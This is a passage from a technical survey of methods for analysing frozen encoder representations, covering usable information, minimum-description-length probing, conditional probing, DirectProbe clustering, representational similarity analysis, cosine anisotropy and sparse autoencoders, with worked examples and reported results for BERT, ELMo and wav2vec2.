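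A BERT vector identifies its word, so it contains all the information in the word's fastText vector, and its true mutual information with the property cannot be lower. The Turkish probe, trained on about 38,000 labelled words, failed to extract all of that information. A measure that reflects how hard the information is to extract is more useful for comparing encoders than one that doesn't.

BERT did better on the grammatical relation between two words, beating fastText in all 11 languages. Pimentel and colleagues describe the gain as at most 12%, the figure for English. That percentage is a share of the total entropy of 4.48 bits, most of which fastText had already removed. BERT removed 0.55 of the 1.00 bit that fastText left, so the gain looks small mainly because it is divided by the total entropy.

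They also considered another view of probing, that an encoder makes information easier to extract. They knew of no rigorous definition of "easier", with one possible exception, and called for more work on it.

### Usable information

The possible exception was a paper by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their idea was to limit the predictor. They first choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

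H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to label y after seeing x. The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with the best prediction made without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

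A small example shows the effect of the restriction. Suppose a representation has two independent coordinates, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label y is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the representation removes all of it, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c, and a higher score means a higher probability that y = 1. The scores are c and w₁ + w₂ + c in the two cases with y = 0, and w₁ + c and w₂ + c in the two with y = 1. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so no weights can make the average score higher when y = 1. Log loss penalises a confident mistake more than it rewards an equally confident success, so the best linear probe gives both labels a probability of one half in every case. Its loss is 1 bit, and the linearly usable information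 is zero.

An MLP with two hidden units can compute the label exactly:

y = g(a + b) − 2g(a + b − 1),

where g again replaces negative numbers with zero. By scaling up this output, the MLP can bring its loss as close to zero as desired. For the family of such MLPs, the usable information is the full 1 bit.

Accuracy would make the linear probe look better. A linear rule that predicts 1 unless both coordinates are 0 is right in three cases out of four. But its probabilities are no better than a coin toss under log loss, because any confidence that lowers the total loss on the three correct cases raises the loss on the fourth by at least as much.

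If the next layer of the encoder computes the XOR and stores it in its own coordinate, a linear probe on that layer can recover the full bit. The layer has added no information in Shannon's sense, but it has created linearly usable information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, but a reader with limited computing power learns far more from the plain text. Their answer to the data-processing argument is that processing can't create information but can make it usable, which is the purpose of an encoder.

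To measure usable information, a researcher trains a probe from the chosen family, much as in ordinary probing, and reports its average log loss on held-out data, which estimates H_V(Y | R). Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for RoBERTa with linear probes in *Conditional probing* (2021). When the probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews, 0.643 bits of uncertainty remained with the averaged input embeddings, 0.462 with layer 7 and 0.583 with layer 12. The first seven layers therefore made 0.18 more bits usable, and the last five made 0.12 of them unusable again, at least for a linear probe on averaged representations.

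A simple family also makes the estimate more reliable. Mutual information between high-dimensional variables is hard to estimate from samples. For linear regression with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues proved that the estimate's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples.

A drawback is that the answer depends on V. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the encoder stores the property. The structural probe's use of squared distances is one such hypothesis. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the definition of usable information to compare representations, and notes that a label in highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information but low usable information.

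### Codelength

Usable information describes the best probe in a family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that probe. Two encoders can have the same usable information even if finding the best probe takes a hundred labelled reviews for one and ten thousand for the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that takes this difference into account.

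They imagine a sender who has the representations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label that the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a good probe makes the message short. But the receiver doesn't start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it.

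The online code handles this without sending any weights. The sender transmits the first block of labels with no model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same kind of probe on that block, from the same random starting point, and get identical probes. The sender uses this probe to encode the second block. Both sides retrain on the two blocks together, and they continue until all the labels have been sent. With t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

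L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

In this invented example, 1,000 reviews are labelled positive or negative. Sending the labels without a model takes 1,000 bits. The table gives the number of bits needed with each of two encoders. Encoder B's probe learns more slowly than encoder A's, although it may match encoder A's once it has all 1,000 labels.

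| Labels sent | Labels already available for training | Bits per label, A | Total bits, A | Bits per label, B | Total bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.30 | 180 | 0.45 | 270 |
| All | | | 460 | | 625 |

The compression ratio is the codelength without a model divided by the codelength with one. It is 1,000 / 460 = 2.2 for A and 1,000 / 625 = 1.6 for B. Accuracy measured only after training on all the data might be the same for both.

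Voita and Titov used a first block of 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the training set at each step. They also tried a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly. Its length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(y | x)].

The first term is the description length of the weights, where α is a distribution agreed in advance and β is the distribution after training. The second is the description length of the labels. Weights that need little precision have short descriptions, so training prunes the units the probe doesn't need. The two codes gave similar results. The online code is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

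To compare pretrained and random encoders, they used ELMo and a copy with random weights everywhere above the word level. These are online codelengths in kilobits for probes on the input embeddings and on the first layer above them:

| Task | Input embeddings | Random layer | Pretrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 175 | 106 | 74 |
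| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Semantic role | 381 | 365 | 212 |

For part of speech, the accuracies were close, at 97.8% for the pretrained layer and 95.7% for the random one, but the code for the random layer was 53% longer (a compression ratio of 38.5, against 58.8 for the pretrained layer). Voita and Titov take this as a sign that codelength separates the encoders better than accuracy does. However, the error rates were 2.2% and 4.3%, which differ by a factor of nearly two. In most of their seven tasks, the ratio between the error rates is about as large as the ratio between the codelengths. Much of codelength's apparent advantage therefore comes from comparing codelengths as a ratio and accuracies near 100% as a difference.

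Compression ratios can also exaggerate the effect of pretraining. For part of speech, random layers raised the ratio by less than half as much as pretrained layers did. But compared with the input embeddings, the random layer saved 168 kilobits and the pretrained layer 270, so the random layer achieved 62% of the pretrained layer's saving. That share was only 12% for phrase type and 9% for semantic roles. So most of the saving for part of speech comes from mixing in neighbouring words, which even a random layer does, while the savings for phrase type and semantic roles depend mostly on what the layer has learned.

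Codelength has a clearer advantage when accuracy ranks tasks in the wrong order. On ELMo's input embeddings, a large MLP reached 96.3% accuracy on the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task and only 93.7% on real parts of speech. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173, because the probe needed far more examples to memorise the random ones. On these embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Researchers who use codelength therefore don't have to search for a selective probe first. Codelength also varied less between random seeds, whereas changing the seed could change which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy.

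These results come from a 2018 recurrent encoder, but the method works for any frozen representation. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to a time-series model and checks that the code for a control task is no shorter than the code without a model.

Codelengths from different datasets are not comparable, because the number of bits grows with the number of labels. The compression ratio corrects for dataset size but not for unequal classes. If 90% of the labels in a two-class dataset are the same, a code that uses only the class frequencies averages 0.47 bits per label, which gives a ratio of 2.1. The entropy of the labels is a fairer reference for such data.

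### Learning curves and Bayesian evidence

A year after the data-processing argument, its first author published a partial answer to it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, defined the information available to a learner who has seen N labelled examples, written d_N:

I(R → T | d_N) = H(T | d_N) − H(T | R, d_N).

The quantity is the difference between the learner's expected loss on new data without the representation and its expected loss with it. Plotting this difference against the number of training examples, N, gives a learning curve that starts at zero. As N grows, the curve converges to the usable information for the learner's family of predictors, which equals the mutual information if that family contains the true distribution. Online codelength instead sums the learner's losses as it sees more data.

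Unlike usable information, this quantity can be negative. With very few labelled examples of English grammatical relations, probes on BERT and its relatives did worse than a predictor that used only label frequencies, because their high-dimensional vectors made overfitting easy. Probes on fastText already beat that baseline. With more data, ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, made the most information available in English, while multilingual BERT made about as much available as fastText in Basque, Marathi and Turkish. Which representation is better can therefore depend on the number of labelled examples. Whether a learning curve also predicts what a fine-tuned classifier will rely on has to be tested separately.

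Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, proposed a single score that balances accuracy against complexity. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some solutions over others before it sees any data. They treat a representation R and a type of probe P as one model and compute the Bayesian evidence, the probability that this model gives to the correct labels before training:

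p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | R, θ) p(θ | P) dθ.

The integral averages the probability of the labels over all settings θ of the probe's weights, in proportion to their prior probability. The evidence is low if the probe is too simple, because no setting fits the labels, and also if it is too flexible, because a probe that can fit almost any labels gives little probability to the correct ones. The evidence is highest for the simplest probe that explains the data well. Its −log₂ is a codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels using a Bayesian probe that updates its distribution over θ after each label.

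Voita and Titov use the same probe for every encoder they compare. Immer and colleagues instead choose the best probe for each representation, from linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers, and compare the resulting scores. This way, a representation isn't penalised for suiting a different kind of probe. The exact integral is intractable for neural probes, so the scores are approximations.

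Immer and colleagues compared representations on 28 tasks, and random vectors never beat pretrained ones. The word-level tasks covered six languages. fastText scored higher than multilingual BERT on tense, while BERT scored higher on grammatical case in every language except Turkish, where fastText scored higher on every word-level task. BERT scored higher on grammatical relations between words in all six languages. They attribute the Turkish result to the language's word structure. Turkish packs much of its grammar into suffixes, and fastText builds its vectors from pieces of words.

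A verb's ending often shows its tense, so context may add little, which could explain why a probe learns tense more efficiently from fastText than from BERT. A relation between words depends more on the rest of the sentence. The result doesn't show that BERT's vectors lack information about tense. The comparison also uses a multilingual BERT, so it is weak evidence about an encoder trained on Turkish alone.

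The method seldom selected a linear probe for word-level tasks or grammatical relations, except with random vectors, so using only linear probes can give a misleading ranking of encoders. Even linear probes on BERT could overfit when nothing restrained their weights. On two tasks that require understanding a whole passage, the evidence for pretrained encoders was barely higher than for random vectors. Immer and colleagues suspect that averaging all the token vectors, as they did, represents the text particularly poorly for those tasks.

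### Information beyond the word itself

Like accuracy, all these measures include whatever can be predicted from the word alone, which can account for most of the score. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, used audiobook recordings in which each word has one of three levels of emphasis. Predicting each word's most common level in the training data was correct 62.0% of the time, and a linear probe on the smaller BERT reached 64.6%. A recurrent network with no pretraining, which started from a random vector for each word, reached 66.6%.

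The usual way to allow for this is to subtract the score of a baseline, such as static embeddings, from the score of the representation. This can mislead when the baseline and the representation contain different parts of the information needed to predict the property. Suppose a layer encodes only the cases where a word's usual tag is wrong, such as "walk" in "a long walk". These cases are rare, so a probe on this layer alone would score lower than a probe on the word embeddings. The difference would be negative even though the layer contains exactly the contextual information the researcher is looking for.

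Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B joined to the representation R. The other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

The representation now only has to supply what the baseline lacks. Conditioning on the baseline would be unnecessary with ordinary mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues proved that, because a contextual vector determines its word, subtracting the baseline's information from the representation's gives the conditional information exactly. With a restricted family of probes, subtraction can give a different result, because a linear probe may be unable to recover everything about the word from R.

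Using linear probes for part of speech on RoBERTa, Hewitt and colleagues found that 0.117 bits of uncertainty remained with layer 4 and 0.161 with layer 12, which suggested that the upper layers had lost some grammatical information. When the probes also received the input embeddings, 0.109 bits remained with layer 4 and 0.116 with layer 12, so the gap shrank from 0.044 bits to 0.007. The word itself supplied most of the information that had become harder to extract, and the contribution of context remained almost intact up to the last layer.

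Conditioning made less difference for other properties. For grammatical relations, the loss between the same two layers shrank from 0.119 to 0.089 bits. For named entities and sentiment, the pattern across layers hardly changed, so the loss of information about individual words does not explain the decline in linearly available sentiment after layer 7.

Hewitt and Liang's selectivity ranked ELMo's second layer above its first for part of speech, although the first had higher accuracy. Conditional probing puts the first layer ahead, with 0.22 bits to the second's 0.20. Subtracting the baseline instead gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which explains part of its lead but not all of it.

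Conditional probing removes only the information that the chosen family of probes can extract from the baseline B. Other correlated properties, such as a word's position, remain unless the researcher adds them to B. A linear probe on the joined vectors also misses information that depends on the interaction between the word and its context, like the interaction between the two coordinates in the XOR example.

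### Predicting the representation from its properties

A researcher may also want to know which of two properties plays the larger part in a representation. Comparing decoding scores doesn't settle this, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. The encoding probe, the reversed probe from *Beyond Decodability* (May 2026), puts the properties on a common scale. It fits a regularised linear regression that predicts the encoder's vectors from all the features together, and measures the unexplained variance:

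UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²,

where SS_res is the sum of the squared prediction errors and SS_tot is the total squared variation of the vectors around their mean. The increase in UV when the study leaves out a group of features is that group's contribution beyond the others.

The main demonstration uses wav2vec2, a speech encoder pretrained on unlabelled audio. Linear decoding probes on single moments of its representation were scored by balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally. They identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the phone (the speech sound) with 70.3%. But removing the phone features raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker did, so the phones accounted for more of the representation despite their lower decoding accuracy.

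The two results are compatible because a property can be easy to decode while taking up little of the variance. Suppose a vector has 100 independent coordinates. One is 0.1 for one speaker and −0.1 for another. The other 99 each have a variance of 1 and don't depend on the speaker. A linear probe can tell the speakers apart perfectly, but their difference makes up only about 0.01% of the total variance. Phones showed a similar pattern in the top layers of a copy of wav2vec2 fine-tuned to identify speakers. Speaker identity explained nearly all the variance in those layers and the phone features almost none, yet a decoding probe still recognised phones above the baseline.

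For text, *Beyond Decodability* used static fastText embeddings to represent lexical information, and syntactic features such as part of speech, grammatical relation and depth in the syntax tree. In BERT, removing either group raised the unexplained variance, but removing the lexical features raised it more. Results were similar for RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The paper concludes that syntax contributes to the representation beyond its correlation with words, but less than lexical information does.

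Both parts of this conclusion depend on the feature sets. The lexical features had 100 dimensions, and a larger group can explain more variance because of its size alone. In a test on wav2vec2, the lexical features kept only about 57% of their contribution when compressed to 25 dimensions, and about 29% when compressed to 10. Comparing the same features across models is therefore safer than ranking different features within one model.

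The independent contribution of syntax is also uncertain, because fastText embeddings are an imperfect proxy for the word. A linear probe recovered part of speech from them with only 62.8% accuracy, compared with 90.8% from RoBERTa's input embeddings, which also lack context, in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments. The texts and tags differ, but the gap suggests that some of the contribution attributed to syntax comes from lexical information that the 100-dimensional fastText embeddings lack. The syntactic features also included the sentence's length and the word's position, which BERT receives as part of its input, so part of the measured contribution may have little to do with grammar. Removing the position features separately would test this.

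The regression is linear, so it can miss features that the encoder combines in nonlinear ways. It is also observational, so a feature that explains much of the variance may lie along directions that have almost no weight in the masked-word head.

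## Distances and clusters in the representation space

Measuring accuracy, codelength or usable information requires training a probe, and training adds noise. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) trained the same classifier ten times to identify the role of a preposition, and its accuracy varied by up to 8 points between runs. They proposed studying how the labelled vectors are arranged instead, which still requires labels but avoids the choice of a probe.

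### DirectProbe: merging points into clusters

Many different classifiers can fit the same training set. Nobody can list them all, but each has to draw its boundaries through the gaps between points with different labels. Zhou and Srikumar's method, DirectProbe, maps those gaps:

1. Treat every labelled vector as a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two clusters with the same label whose centres are closest, and merge them.
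3. Compute the convex hull of the merged cluster, the smallest convex region that contains all its points. If it overlaps the hull of a cluster with another label, undo the merge and rule out that pair.
4. Repeat until no pair is left to merge.

Two hulls are separate exactly when a flat boundary can pass between them. To check this, DirectProbe looks for a vector w and a number b such that w · x + b is at least 1 for every point x in one cluster and at most −1 for every point x in the other. Standard optimisation software can determine whether such a w and b exist.

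If the procedure ends with one cluster per label, a linear boundary can separate any two labels in the training data. If it ends with more clusters than labels, at least two labels overlap. For example, if verbs form a ring around nouns on a plane, the verbs need at least three clusters, because the convex hull of the whole ring would contain the nouns.

For part of speech, which has 17 labels, DirectProbe found 17 clusters in both sizes of BERT, the smaller RoBERTa and ELMo, but 1,487 in the larger RoBERTa. A linear classifier agreed with these results, fitting the training data perfectly for the first four encoders and with 99.97% accuracy for the larger RoBERTa, an error of only about five words out of 16,860. The cluster count therefore works as a yes-or-no test of linear separability but is a poor measure of how far a representation departs from it.

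A positive result can also be easy to get in a space with many dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 769 points in general position into any two groups. The training set for preposition roles has 4,282 examples and 46 labels, so two typical labels together have fewer than 200 points. DirectProbe would probably separate most such pairs even if the labels were random. Running it on random labels, as in a control task, would show how much of the result depends on the encoder.

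Zhou and Srikumar compared 21 classifiers on five tasks and five encoders to see whether a linear classifier would suffice in practice. In 24 of the 25 combinations of task and encoder, each label formed a single cluster, but a linear classifier had the best test accuracy in only seven of those 24. The loss from using a linear classifier can be small. For preposition roles on BERT, logistic regression reached about 76% and the best neural network 77.5%. One cluster per label therefore means that a linear classifier can fit the training data, but another classifier may still do better on new data.

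DirectProbe also measures the gap between two clusters by training a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both groups, and doubling its margin. Across the 12 layers of BERT, the smallest gap between differently labelled clusters and the accuracy of the best classifier both rose and then fell. However, the gap depends on the scale of the vectors, so doubling every vector in a layer would double the gap without making the labels any easier to separate.

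The gaps also indicated which labels a classifier would confuse. Zhou and Srikumar split the range of distances on BERT's last layer into three equal parts and counted the best classifier's errors in each:

| Task | Label pairs in the closest third of the range | Errors in the closest third of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 54% | 97.2% |
| Preposition function | 42% | 96.9% |
| Part of speech | 75% | 99.2% |
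| Relation between two nouns | 44% | 93.2% |
| Grammatical relation | 86% | 99.97% |

The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because 86% of the label pairs were already in the closest group. Label frequency may explain part of the pattern in every task. Frequent labels produce more errors, and they also add more points to their clusters, which can only enlarge the clusters' hulls and bring them closer to others.

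Finally, assigning each test example to its nearest cluster gives an estimate of how well a good classifier would do. With BERT, this reached 93.6% for part of speech, against 94.1% for the best classifier, and 86.2% against 86.3% for preposition function. It fell further short for relations between nouns (80.3% against 86.4%) and for grammatical relations (87.5% against 91.5%). It also ranked the encoders imperfectly, placing ELMo third of five for noun relations even though ELMo's best classifier was the least accurate. Clustering is much faster, though, taking between one minute and three hours per task, while tuning the classifiers took between 50 minutes and 20 hours. This makes DirectProbe convenient for comparing many layers, or the same encoder before and after fine-tuning.

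### Representational similarity analysis

DirectProbe needs discrete labels, but representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, can compare an encoder with anything that defines a distance between inputs, including syntax trees. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) describe the calculation in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*. A researcher measures the distance between every pair of inputs, first using the encoder's representations and then using the property of interest, and computes the correlation between the two sets of distances. Distances are symmetric, so each pair is counted only once.

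Take four sentences and an imaginary encoder with two dimensions:

- A: "The kettle is excellent", at (0, 1)
- B: "The kettle is awful", at (0, 0)
- C: "The film is excellent", at (4, 1)
- D: "The film is awful", at (4, 0)

There are six pairs. A distance of 0 in the last two columns means that the sentences have the same topic or sentiment, and 1 means that they differ:

| Pair | Distance in the encoder | Distance in topic | Distance in sentiment |
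|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| A–C | 4.0 | 1 | 0 |
| A–D | 4.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B–C | 4.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B–D | 4.0 | 1 | 0 |
| C–D | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

The encoder's distances have a correlation of almost 1 with topic and −0.47 with sentiment. The sentiment correlation is negative because there are so few sentences. With many sentences of each kind, it would be about 0.15. Sentiment can be decoded perfectly from the second coordinate, but it scores low in representational similarity analysis (RSA) because topic produces most of the distance.

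Chrupała and Alishahi found the same difference in a small recurrent encoder trained to evaluate expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)). Linear regression predicted how deeply an expression was nested with a correlation of 0.70, while the RSA score for nesting depth was 0.05. They also found that RSA, like probing, needs an untrained baseline, because an untrained encoder's RSA score with syntactic similarity was −0.33 rather than zero.

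They then compared the larger BERT's [CLS] vectors with the syntax trees of 2,002 English sentences. They measured the distance between two trees by how many fragments the trees shared, with the words removed. At the best layer, the correlation was 0.32 for trained BERT, 0.14 for an untrained copy and 0.18 for a plain count of the words. Under a stricter measure of shared structure, the correlations were 0.18 for trained BERT, −0.07 for the untrained copy and −0.01 for the word count. Pretraining therefore brought the arrangement of the vectors closer to syntax, though syntax accounts for only a small part of it.

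Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is better suited to comparing two hypotheses than to measuring one. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, asked which noun most affects the vector of "are" in sentences like "The doctors by the cars are ugly". For each hypothesis, they joined the verb's static GloVe vector to a noun's, then compared the distances between these joined vectors with the distances between BERT's verb vectors. The correlation was highest for the subject ("doctors"), at 0.524, even though the other noun ("cars") is closer to the verb. It was 0.478 for the other noun and 0.440 for a noun from outside the sentence. In a second experiment, pronoun vectors matched the nouns the pronouns referred to slightly better than other nouns, regardless of which noun came first in the sentence.

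A network can use a property even when its RSA score for that property is low. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network classified new inputs perfectly on both, so its output layer was using both. Yet in the layer just below the output, the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one about 5%. By RSA, this network closely resembled one trained on the linear feature alone and looked very different from one trained on the nonlinear feature alone. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports the original experiments and attributes the problem partly to Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to variance.

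*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) helps to explain these cases. It shows that several popular similarity measures are equivalent to the average agreement between linear decoders over many possible targets. This average can be low even if the decoders agree on the one target a researcher cares about. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* reaches a related conclusion. If two representations hold the same information about the input, they are equally informative for every task that depends on it, but they can also be equally informative about sentiment while differing in everything else.

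### A narrow cone and a few dominant dimensions

Many studies of BERT measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|).

If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine of 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the vectors instead lie in a narrow cone, with an average cosine above 0 in almost every layer of BERT, ELMo and the text generator GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

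The meaning of a raw cosine score depends on how similar random words in the same layer are. If random words average 0.99, two occurrences of "kettle" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average pair of random words, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that context has hardly changed the word's vector. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts this average from the raw score.

Subtracting an average corrects the level of the scores but not the differences between pairs. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into each dimension's contribution, uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|), and averaged each contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of the smaller BERT, the average cosine was 0.51, and one of the 768 dimensions contributed 88% of it. In the static embeddings they tested, no dimension contributed much more than a tenth of the average cosine.

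That dimension also determined which pairs looked similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed it and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. The corresponding figure for layer 12 was 21%. For Euclidean distance, the values recomputed without the most variable dimension explained 43% of the variance in the original distances in layer 11 and 99% in layer 12. The distortion therefore depends on the layer and the measure.

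The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity often responded to full stops or to the first position in the text. Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much these dimensions affect word prediction by setting one dimension at a time to zero and measuring the change in the predicted word probabilities. The dominant dimensions often had more effect than others, but far less than their effect on cosine similarity would suggest. This mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer than in GPT-2's. Two words that are close by cosine similarity may therefore share little that matters for predicting a word.

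The simplest remedy is to standardise each dimension. For a vector x, this means computing

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension i over a corpus. Every dimension then has the same variance. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosines with human ratings of how similar two words are, averaging each word's vectors over at least 200 sentences. Standardising improved the match in all layers of all four models except the early layers of BERT. The upper layers, which had seemed much worse than the middle ones, now did about as well. The apparent loss of word meaning in those layers came mostly from a few dimensions.

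Standardising hardly affects a linear probe, because the probe can rescale the dimensions itself, though a penalty on large weights can make a small difference. For the same reason, standardising cannot change whether two of DirectProbe's hulls overlap. It does change the size of the gaps between them, and it can change an RSA score.

### Sentence vectors under cosine similarity and logistic regression

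Researchers once commonly used BERT's untuned vectors to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested this on seven datasets in which people had rated pairs of sentences for similarity. They measured the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between the ratings and the cosine similarity of the sentence vectors. They then used the same kinds of vectors, still frozen, as inputs to logistic regression on seven classification tasks, including SST, where the task is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

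| Sentence vector | Similarity ratings (correlation × 100) | Average classification accuracy | Sentiment accuracy on SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, [CLS] | 29.2 | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| BERT, average of token vectors | 54.8 | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| GloVe, average of word vectors | 61.3 | 81.5% | 80.2% |

BERT's averaged token vectors did worse than averaged GloVe embeddings when sentences were compared by cosine similarity, and its [CLS] vector did far worse. Euclidean and Manhattan distance did no better than cosine. But both kinds of BERT vector beat GloVe when used as inputs to logistic regression. Reimers and Gurevych explain that cosine similarity treats all dimensions equally, while logistic regression can give each one its own weight. The two methods were also tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the logistic regression results mean that the poor similarity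 scores aren't evidence that [CLS] contains little about the sentence.

Standardising gives all dimensions equal weight even when their values differ in size, which may not suit a given task. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it on words, so their results don't show how much standardising would reduce BERT's deficit on sentences.

### What a missing cluster proves

Many papers include a t-SNE plot, which shows each text as a point in two dimensions. The t-SNE algorithm converts the distances from each vector to the others into probabilities, with higher probabilities for nearer vectors. It then arranges the points so that the probabilities computed from their positions in the plot match the original ones as closely as possible. The plot mainly preserves which texts are close to each other, so distances between separate groups are hard to interpret.

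In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) plotted the final [CLS] vectors of BERT and RoBERTa for the film-review sentences in SST. With the pretrained encoders, positive and negative sentences were mixed together, and Zhao and colleagues call them "clearly not separable". After fine-tuning, the two classes formed almost separate groups. The mixing in the first plots does not prove that the pretrained [CLS] vector holds no information about sentiment.

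The plot shows only that sentiment does not determine which sentences are near neighbours. Sentiment is still linearly decodable from BERT's [CLS] vector. In Reimers and Gurevych's experiment on the same collection of sentences, logistic regression predicted sentiment from the frozen vector with 84% accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%. GloVe word vectors scored 80%, so much of the sentiment is available from the words alone.

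A linear probe can separate two classes even when they are mixed together in a plot of the representations. Suppose a vector has 768 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1 within each class, and sentiment affects only one of them, which averages 1.5 for positive reviews and −1.5 for negative ones. A linear probe on that dimension is right 93% of the time. The average squared distance is 1,536 between reviews with the same sentiment and 1,545 between reviews with opposite sentiment. Squared distances have a standard deviation of about 78, so a difference of 9 has little effect on which reviews are neighbours, and a plot that preserves the neighbours would mix the two classes.

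If the vectors for a set of reviews don't cluster by sentiment, a developer who wants to use raw distances to group the reviews by sentiment without labels should expect poor results. The missing clusters are much less of a concern if the developer has a few thousand labelled reviews to train a classifier.

The algorithm that produces visible clusters doesn't identify what distinguishes them. Two groups of reviews could differ in sentiment, product, length or final punctuation, and several of these may be correlated in the data. Zhao and colleagues' plots rely on the dataset's sentiment labels to identify the groups as positive and negative. Colouring the same plot by other known properties can reveal a rival explanation, but only if someone has labelled those properties. Researchers face the same difficulty with sparse autoencoders, which split a representation into many features without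 using labels, so people have to work out what each feature means.

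## Sparse features learned without labels

Training a probe requires labels, but a sparse autoencoder learns features without them, and researchers need labels only afterwards to interpret those features. Protein models are good for testing this method. ESM-2 was trained without task labels, and researchers can check its features against biologists' large databases of what the parts of known proteins do.

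### Rebuilding a vector from a few active features

For a vector x from one layer of the frozen encoder, a sparse autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is usually many times longer than x, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the representation space. A feature is one entry of f together with its direction, and the entry's value, the feature's activation, gives the amount of that direction in the rebuilt vector. Training minimises

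‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero.

The penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose x lies exactly along one feature's direction, at a distance a from the origin, and the direction has length 1. If the feature's activation is f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2 instead of f = a. The top-k rule avoids this by keeping the k largest activations, setting the others to zero and training on the reconstruction error alone.

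An autoencoder can have more features than the vector has dimensions because several concepts can share the same dimensions if they rarely occur together. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose three concepts in a plane have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The vector (2, 0) contains the first concept at strength 2. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which rebuild the vector exactly. The first coordinate alone would not reliably indicate any one concept, because all three concepts change it. If the first two concepts occur together at strength 1, their activations are 0.5 each instead of 1, so the scheme depends on sparsity.

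### Matching features to protein annotations

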